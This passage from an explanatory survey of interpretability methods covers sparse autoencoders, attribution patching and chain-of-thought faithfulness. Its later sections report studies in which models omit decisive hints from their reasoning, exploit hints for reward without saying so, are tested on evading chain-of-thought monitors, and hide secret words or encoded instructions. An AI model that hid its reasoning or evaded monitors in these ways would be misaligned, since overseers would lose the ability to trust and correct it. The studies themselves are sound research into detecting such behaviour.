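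Covert and colleagues first ask how a removal method removes something, and that question applies to internal components too. Some researchers set an activation to zero or to its average, or add random noise. Patching replaces it with a value the model computed for a similar input, which is less artificial. The combination may still be unnatural, because one clean activation among corrupted ones might never occur in normal use.

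### Saturation inside the model

The film review example gave misleading scores of 0 because either word alone was enough. The same thing can happen to components. Suppose a network computes two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and its output is

f = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

The clean run has activations (1, 1) and output 1, and the corrupted run has (0, 0) and output 0. Restoring h₁ in the corrupted run gives f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1. Removing h₁ from the clean run gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0, because h₂ is still 1.

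Attribution patching estimates these effects with a gradient. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the calculation:

estimateₖ = (clean hₖ − corrupted hₖ) × ∂f/∂hₖ

They take the derivative in the corrupted run, where it is 1. In the clean run, the derivative is 0 because the sum is above the cap.

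| Measurement | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one unit in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove one unit from the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate in the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the input features, the direction of the experiment predicts which results agree, and whether a method uses gradients or perturbation does not. Restoring a unit tests whether it is enough to bring the output back, and removing it tests whether the output depends on it with everything else intact. For the function h₁ × h₂ the answers are reversed, since restoring one unit does nothing and removing one destroys the output. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss every component that matters. With two units, the average of the two effects is the Shapley value, here 0.5 each. Neuron Shapley, a method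 that Zhang and colleagues list, applies Shapley values to the neurons of real networks, where calculating them requires sampling.

The gradient estimate is exact in this example only because the function is linear between 0 and 1. If the clean activations were (3, 0), restoring h₁ would still raise the output by 1, but the estimate would be 3. Attribution patching is popular because it takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, while patching each head of GPT-2 small separately takes 144 runs. It makes sense to use the estimate to choose candidates and then patch those one at a time.

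### One grid for inputs, training data and components

Zhang and colleagues argue that three research communities have developed much the same methods under different names. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, data attribution scores the training examples, and component attribution scores the parts of the network. Each uses perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

| | Input features | Training examples | Components |
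|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | activation patching |
| Gradient | Integrated Gradients | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Leave-one-out retraining removes one training example, trains the model again and records how a prediction changes. It is occlusion applied to the training data, and it is saturated in the same way if two examples teach the model the same fact. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining:

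influence = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula gives the effect on the test loss of giving the training example slightly more weight, so a negative value means the example helps. The derivation assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but researchers have applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

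Datamodels train the same architecture on many subsets of the training data and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were present. COAR similarly scores each model component so that summing the scores of any removed set gives a good prediction of how the output changes.

The grid improves on the older surveys because it separates the operation from the thing that receives the score, as the fourth and fifth questions do. It also shows where methods are missing. For example, second derivatives are common for training data and available for inputs, but Zhang and colleagues list no component method that uses them. They also point out that the old distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods does not apply across the whole grid, because every component method needs access to the components.

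Its rows still overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can also be seen as a perturbation method. Methods in the same cell can also give different results. Restoring and removing a component both count as perturbation, but they gave 1 and 0 above.

The grid also leaves out every method that doesn't score existing elements, such as counterfactual pictures and written explanations. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention a few other omissions, including nonlinear surrogate models and a data method that uses reinforcement learning. Their most important omission is the sparse autoencoder, which they exclude because it learns new components instead of scoring those the network already has.

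### Learning the units

Researchers want new components because individual neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons, each as a direction in activation space, and that only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. It has two steps:

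z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first step turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of which should be zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, the columns of W₂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

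The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

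This loss contains nothing about the rest of the network. It favors a short description of the activations, but doesn't test whether later layers compute with the same units. Newer versions replace the penalty with a hard limit, such as TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature values and sets the others to zero. SAEs have many features. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

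Nobody can name that many features by hand, so another language model usually does it. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy receives only the description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The share it gets right is the feature's interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5. The resulting explanation therefore depends on two trained models besides the network being explained: the SAE that found the feature and the language model that named it.

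### Links between features

A feature can be active without affecting the output, so a list of active features doesn't yet explain that output. One way to find the features that do affect it is to apply the methods above to features instead of heads. Sparse feature circuits, which Zhang and colleagues describe, use attribution patching to find the SAE features that matter for a task.

Attribution graphs go further and connect features across layers for one prompt. In the usual construction, researchers replace each feed-forward block with a relative of the SAE called a transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input through sparse features. They also hold the attention weights at the values they had for this prompt, along with the factors that rescale activations to a standard size. The path from one feature to a later one is then linear, and the strength of the link is

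link from i to j = activation of i × ∂(input to j)/∂(activation of i)

If a "France" feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a later "Paris" feature, the link between them has a strength of 2. This calculation is input × gradient with features in place of pixels. The links into a feature, plus constants and a remainder, add up exactly to its input. As in Steerling-8B, the sum is exact because the remainder includes everything the learned features failed to capture.

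The graph shares two limits with the older methods. Because it holds the attention weights fixed, it does not explain why the model attended to one token and not another, which was also the weakness of CP-LRP. The second limit is saturation. The capped function equals 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), and in the clean run the ReLU outputs 0. A graph that shows only active features would leave this unit out and attribute the whole output to the constant 1, although the output is 1 only because h₁ and h₂ switched the unit off.

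The number of feature activations is also a practical problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from the company that develops the Claude models, describes using SAE features to monitor transcripts and build attribution graphs. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of which concern syntax or single tokens. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned numerical reasoning, while the strongest feature of the one trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

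Averaging also loses detail. A language model judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary ones. But when choosing the more complete description of a turn, it preferred the averaged features in 77% of cases. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

### Why SAEs end up in two categories

Some surveys would classify SAEs as concept-based methods, and others as mechanistic interpretability. Both labels are reasonable, because SAEs explain a model through named concepts, as TCAV does, and analyse its internal activations, as patching does. TCAV also uses a direction in those activations, but it starts with a named concept, whereas people name SAE features after finding them, as they do with the channels in CRP.

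Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. This description is useful because it shows that a known objection to probes also applies to SAEs, namely that they can detect information the model never uses. Calling an SAE "mechanistic" can hide that objection. By the fourth question, an SAE fits a model to data rather than differentiating or perturbing anything, so claims about causes need a further experiment, such as removing a feature or changing its value.

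### Tests against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features are better than simpler methods for finding a concept in a model. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, taken from the published labels of SAE features for these models. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contain the concept, and the other half are ordinary answers from the Gemma model under test.

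In the detection task, a method scores new texts for the presence of a concept. The result is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering task, the method has to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

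| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the resulting vector. It beat the SAEs on both tasks, but LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and plain prompting did far better at steering.

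The detection result reflects the labels more than the features. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 without any change to the SAE. They acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. The task was also easy, since counting words scored 0.914. Better feature selection did not improve steering, though. The gap between detection and steering is wider for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that reveals a concept is not necessarily one that the model uses to express it. The score for Integrated Gradients means little here, since the method was designed to explain predictions, not to detect concepts.

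Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features of Gemma-2-9B with user tags from posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on topics from cooking to physics. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. For several forums, steering with these features did about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, though worse than prompting.

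But AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the features that fit best. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they are simpler, so some of the gain comes from easier concepts. A random sample of 100 features with their published labels roughly reproduced the low AxBench result. Jørgensen and Hansen's chosen features still steered better than random ones when given the old published labels, so the selection matters as well as the naming. The two papers are compatible because some SAE features steer well, while a typical feature with its automatic label does not. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept, so that does not explain the difference.

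### Tests against random networks and random features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2018 weight-randomisation tests to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they replaced a trained model's usual token vectors with random noise that differed each time the same word appeared. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

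In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially for the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. Random networks have learned nothing about language, so a high score cannot show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

One feature from an untrained network responded to the token "trainers" in a text about tennis coaches and in another about running shoes. Its description began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Such examples suggest that an SAE can find features in random networks that amount to single words, which are easy to describe, because random weights still turn the same token into similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. This number rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. The measure therefore separates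 trained models from random ones, although it is only a rough sign of how abstract a feature is.

Adebayo and colleagues kept the explanation method fixed, randomised the classifier and found that some heatmaps hardly changed. Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each random network, and its features were different. Only the average scores stayed similar. Their result therefore casts doubt on using those scores to grade a method, whereas the 2018 result casts doubt on certain methods themselves. The causes are related, however, because in both cases people can mistake structure in the input for something the model has learned. The picture stayed visible in the input × gradient heatmaps, and the words stay recognisable in a random transformer because every token starts from its own vector.

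Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct sparsity and number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of real features, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units.

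Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three constrained versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. One version froze the feature directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the weights that determine when a feature is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with the random start at 0.8 or more. The table gives the results they report for particular SAE types and sparsity levels.

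| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen activation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that random baselines match trained SAEs, but this conclusion depends largely on the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing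 facts.

Frozen directions matched the trained ones only in concept detection. Among 73,728 features, some will fit almost any concept by chance, so this test deserves little weight. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves, and that seems right.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) found a clearer difference when it compared an SAE with a random encoder that has the same 131,072 features and almost the same average number of active ones. The test used biomedical matching tasks, with a score of 1 if the correct match ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The SAE's average score was 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random encoder's, and the random features did worse than the plain activations. The control was imperfect because 11% of the random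 features never became active in the calibration sample. Still, sparse random codes do not explain the SAE's advantage here, which suggests that a demanding task can show a benefit that the usual scores miss.

### Features that are active but not necessary

All these comparisons judge SAEs by averages, but someone who relies on a particular feature needs evidence about that feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) compares the effects of individual SAE features in two Pythia models with those of random directions and of other features that are active equally often. It chooses features on one part of the data and tests them on another. The selection was itself a source of error, because ranking features by how often they were active produced a list of "most interpretable" features that all responded most strongly to the word "the".

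Munigety then trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for the task with the two names, and found fifteen features that were each strongly active for one particular name. Removing one of these features lowered the score difference for its name by about 0.7, so the features affect the output. But the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly when all fifteen were removed at once. This may be because the average margin is 3.73, so a sizeable loss can leave the answer unchanged, or because the rest of the activation contains the same information, as h₂ did for h₁. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE.

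The features that distinguished the names most sharply also tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). This is weak evidence if it rests on those fifteen features alone, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing features by how sharply they distinguish the names. When Munigety reworded the prompts, patching head 9 in layer 9 still gave a recovery of 0.96. Munigety also tried new names and new objects. Under these changes to the prompts, the features' effects on the output fell considerably even where they were active in the same pattern as before, so someone using those activations to monitor the model would have seen nothing unusual.

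## Language models that explain their own answers

A second language model usually writes the description of an SAE feature. A language model can also explain its own answers. It may write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it may answer first and justify its answer when someone asks. Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They produce a reasoning trace and then a separate answer for the user.

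### Before and after the answer

A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including what it has just written. If it writes "3 × 4 = 12" before its answer, the answer can depend on that line, and changing the line to "3 × 4 = 15" may change the answer. If it does, the reasoning is part of the computation and meets Gao and colleagues' causal criterion for an intrinsic explanation. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

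Reasoning that influences the answer can still leave out other influences. In a concept bottleneck the prediction is g(c(x)), so everything has to pass through the named concepts. If c(x) is the written reasoning, a language model instead computes

answer = g(c(x), x)

because it still has access to the prompt while it writes the answer. This is a hybrid bottleneck whose side channel contains the entire prompt. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. That remark can make C more likely directly, or it can lead the model to write arguments for C, and in neither case does the professor have to appear in the reasoning.

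The seven questions separate the two kinds of text on only a few points.

| Question | Reasoning before the answer | Justification afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | during the prediction, through training or a prompt | after the prediction |
| Access | outputs, if the provider shows the reasoning | outputs |
| What it explains | one answer | one answer |
| Operation | writing text that the answer can depend on | writing text about an existing answer |
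| Unit | sentences | sentences |
| Vocabulary | the model's own | the model's own |
| Check | edit the text, or plant a cause and look for it | see whether it predicts other answers |

The justification is post-hoc in both senses, since it comes after training and after the prediction. But unlike an explanation from LIME or a separate text generator, it comes from the model being explained. Researchers disagree about how much that helps. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, note that such a model can in principle have access to all the logic behind its prediction, and that at least the same weights produce both the prediction and the justification. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, argue that the model has access only to its hidden states and the input text, not to its own reasoning. But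 the computation happens in the hidden states, so this alone doesn't rule out an accurate report.

### Is the intrinsic/post-hoc pair exhaustive?

Madsen and colleagues argue that "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" are not the only possible approaches to explanation. They define an intrinsic model as one with the explanation built into its architecture, and a post-hoc method as one that explains a model developed without regard for explanation. They think both approaches have disappointed. Intrinsic designs often constrain only part of the network. In older attention models, for example, the attention weights show how much each intermediate vector counts, but a recurrent network has already combined information from several words in each vector. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that others then refute, and they have no guaranteed way to tell which ones are faithful.

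They describe three alternatives.

- Developers can train a model so that an explanation method becomes faithful for it. For instance, an explainer picks out a few words and the predictor sees only those. The danger is that the explainer makes the decision itself. It could keep "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one, and the predictor would learn to read the verdict from that choice. One remedy is to train the two separately.
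- Developers can make faithfulness measurable. They train the model on partly masked text, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B, and then search for the explanation that does best on a removal test. This has worked with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two ordinary language models, without changes to their architecture.
- The model can output an explanation along with its prediction. Madsen and colleagues' main example is chat models such as ChatGPT.

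Their definitions do leave a gap, because developers can train a model for explanation without changing its architecture. The argument is weaker as a claim about the old stage question. In the second alternative, masking happens during training and the removal test afterwards, so a scheme that allows two answers to the stage question can already describe it. The beliefs they attribute to the two camps also leave no middle ground, since one camp holds that only models designed for explanation are explainable and the other denies it. The first two alternatives keep the design requirement and meet it by training. So the argument mostly shows that "intrinsic" had combined the aim of making a model explainable with one way of achieving it.

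Self-explanation is the more serious exception, since it needs neither a special architecture nor an outside method. But the category combines the two kinds of text in the table, and Madsen and colleagues' main objection applies more to justifications than to reasoning. They argue, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* does, that training favours convincing explanations over faithful ones because the people who judge them have no insight into how the model works. This is a good reason to distrust justifications. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers instead rewards reasoning that leads to the right answer. That should make the reasoning more useful to the model, but it doesn't reward mentioning every cause of the answer.

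### Planting a cause and looking for it

Researchers usually test these explanations by introducing an influence on the answer that they control and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as example answers in a positional pattern or a suggestion from an authority figure. These features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

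Those were not yet reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They also found signs that training with reward models, which score responses in place of a human rater, makes responses less faithful.

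Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, they found the reasoning mentioned a hint that influenced the answer 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters.

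1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option.
3. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as influential.
4. Language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

This took 41,832 runs and produced 10,276 influential cases, not counting a sixth type of hint that only reordered the options. Young judged every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a matching keyword was enough to count the hint as acknowledged, and three other models voted on the cases without one. The table shows the percentage of influential hints that count as acknowledged.

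| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata contains the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor's opinion ranks second to last by the Claude judge and first by the keyword method, probably because a trace can mention the professor but give other reasons for the answer. That satisfies the keyword rule but not a judge that checks whether the answer depends on the professor's opinion. The ranking of models changes too. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh with 68.3% by the Claude judge and first with 98.9% by the keyword method.

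Results for DeepSeek-R1 alone include 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%, the last two from the same runs. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition. A single percentage therefore depends about as much on the test as on the model. Differences between models within one study are more informative. Young's models range from 39.7% to 89.9% when Claude is the judge, with no clear relation to model size.

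Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer text separately for keywords. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer text in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer could leave out the hint simply because the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to list what had influenced them. Either way, a user who sees only the answer text will usually not learn about the hint.

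*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that leaving out a hint is different from being unfaithful, because a network's computation may not be expressible as a complete step-by-step account. That is a fair reason not to call a whole trace false over one omission. But in these tests the omitted hint changed the answer, so an auditor who asks why the model chose that answer still gets an explanation without the decisive cause. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and the hint results support at least the claim that they are not sufficient.

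The problem also occurs with naturally worded prompts that contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes rationalised an answer without disclosing the systematic bias behind it, and sometimes used plainly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models did better than others but still showed both problems.

### When the task requires written reasoning

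METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model that can't solve a task without intermediate steps has to put those steps somewhere, where they may be visible. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR tested this with two Claude models and one Qwen model.

METR gave the models maths problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues were trivial, while others required doing a calculation or solving a puzzle. METR measured how often a model could work out each clue when it had to answer immediately. The three clues it copied from an earlier Anthropic test were trivial for every model, so the models didn't need to write anything about them.

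METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that the numbers came from a dream but then works out 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 7 = 23. This reasoning is unfaithful under the strict definition because it hides the clue, but it passes under the relaxed one because it includes every major step. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

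A separate language model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. This is impressive, but most of its flags would be false if clue use were rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would flag about 10 real cases and 380 false ones. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that the prompt could have made them mention the clues more often.

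A more important limit of the result is that some of the causes people most want to find are simple. A lender who asks whether an applicant's sex influenced a decision can't rely on this argument, because a model can favour men without a calculation. The argument suits complicated plans, such as sabotage over several steps, much better.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested a similar idea from Emmons and colleagues on 11 newer models. The study compared how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it with how often it chose the same option when given no hint. With simple hints, the first rate was higher for every model, by 3 to 38 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. With hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. This is weaker support than METR's, because the models mostly ignored the complex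 hints, and Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether they were unable to decode them or less inclined to use them.

Dhoot then measured how much each model needs written reasoning for a given hint:

necessity = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

If a model decodes a hint every time with reasoning and 25% of the time without it, the reasoning has a necessity of 0.75. Most models needed to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Whether reasoning is necessary therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so a guarantee established for one model may not hold for a more capable successor.

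Surprisingly, models usually wrote about the hint even when they didn't need to. They left it out at most 30% of the time in every combination of model and task. That is good news for now, but models could stop mentioning the hint if training penalised it, since they don't need to write about it.

There are already signs that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's looped architecture alarmed some safety experts, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until reasoning steps become completely opaque. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it produces any text.

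### Using a justification to predict other answers

Planting a hint tests for one known cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

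gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. All the questions had two possible answers, and most came from tables of data about patients, employees or bank customers.

Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. A simpler possibility is that a model's explanation and its next answer reflect the same general tendency. For example, a model that generally treats age as the main risk factor will probably mention age in its explanation and also rely on it for the next patient. The explanation would then predict well even if the model had no access to how it computed the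 first answer.

The study also randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the main result isn't specific to justifications. The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with human participants as well as language models, but treats predictability as a measure of an explanation's usefulness, which seems the safer interpretation.

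Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and Mayne and colleagues put the share at 5% to 15%, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which showed that the principle, though it sounds reasonable, had not determined the answer.

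### What "local explanation" hides

Surveys of language-model explanation often list explanations written by the model alongside heatmaps. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists four types of local explanation: feature attribution, attention-based, example-based and natural language. Atakishiyev and colleagues list natural language explanations, chain of thought, retrieval-augmented generation and feature attribution. Retrieval gives the model outside documents, which can help a reader check the facts in an answer but don't show how the model used those documents.

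All of these concern a single output, so the label "local" is correct. But Atakishiyev and colleagues define a local explanation as a simple function fitted to the model near one input, as in LIME. A paragraph of text is not a function, and it is not fitted to the model's outputs on similar inputs. Mayne and colleagues compare self-explanations to LIME and SHAP, but in their test a predictor turns the text into guesses about new inputs. The function then consists of the text and its reader, so a different reader may produce a different function.

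The surveys also disagree about which stage these explanations belong to. Atakishiyev and colleagues call natural language explanations a post-hoc narrative. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) gives "self-rationalizing outputs" as an example of ante-hoc explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third value, "prompt-time", for both chain of thought and self-explanation. "Prompt-time" correctly indicates that the text appears while the model is running, but not whether it appears early enough to affect the answer.

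After their main categories, Atakishiyev and colleagues also divide methods by whether they explain before predicting, predict before explaining, or do both jointly. This distinction matters for a language model because the order determines which tests make sense. Editing a chain of thought can show whether the answer that follows depends on it. The same test doesn't work on a justification written afterward, because the model has already given its answer.

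## Models trained to describe another model's activations

Researchers can copy activations out of a language model and give them to a second language model trained to describe them, instead of asking the first model to explain itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) credit this approach to Pan and colleagues (2024), who used the name LatentQA for the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations.

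### Asking questions about activations

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model (the model being explained) with a small set of added weights, trained so that the copy can take activations as input. It works in four steps.

1. The target model processes a text, and the researcher records its activations at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token per activation and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
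3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

4. The oracle answers in ordinary text.

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula gives v the same length as h before adding it to h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result. One oracle can therefore accept vectors of very different lengths, including the difference between two activations, but it receives no information about their original lengths.

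Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about one million examples of three kinds.

- Questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The activations come from a conversation in which the assistant had been told to talk like a pirate, for example, and the oracle has to describe its tone.
- Yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement true.
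- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text behind the activations. This needs no labels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

In all three kinds, the correct answer comes from the text or its labels, because nobody has labels for what the target model computed. The tests have to check whether the oracle also learns to report that computation.

### Tests with hidden information

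The most informative tests use models with a secret that isn't in the prompt. One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints for a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so these results show that the oracles can generalise beyond that data.

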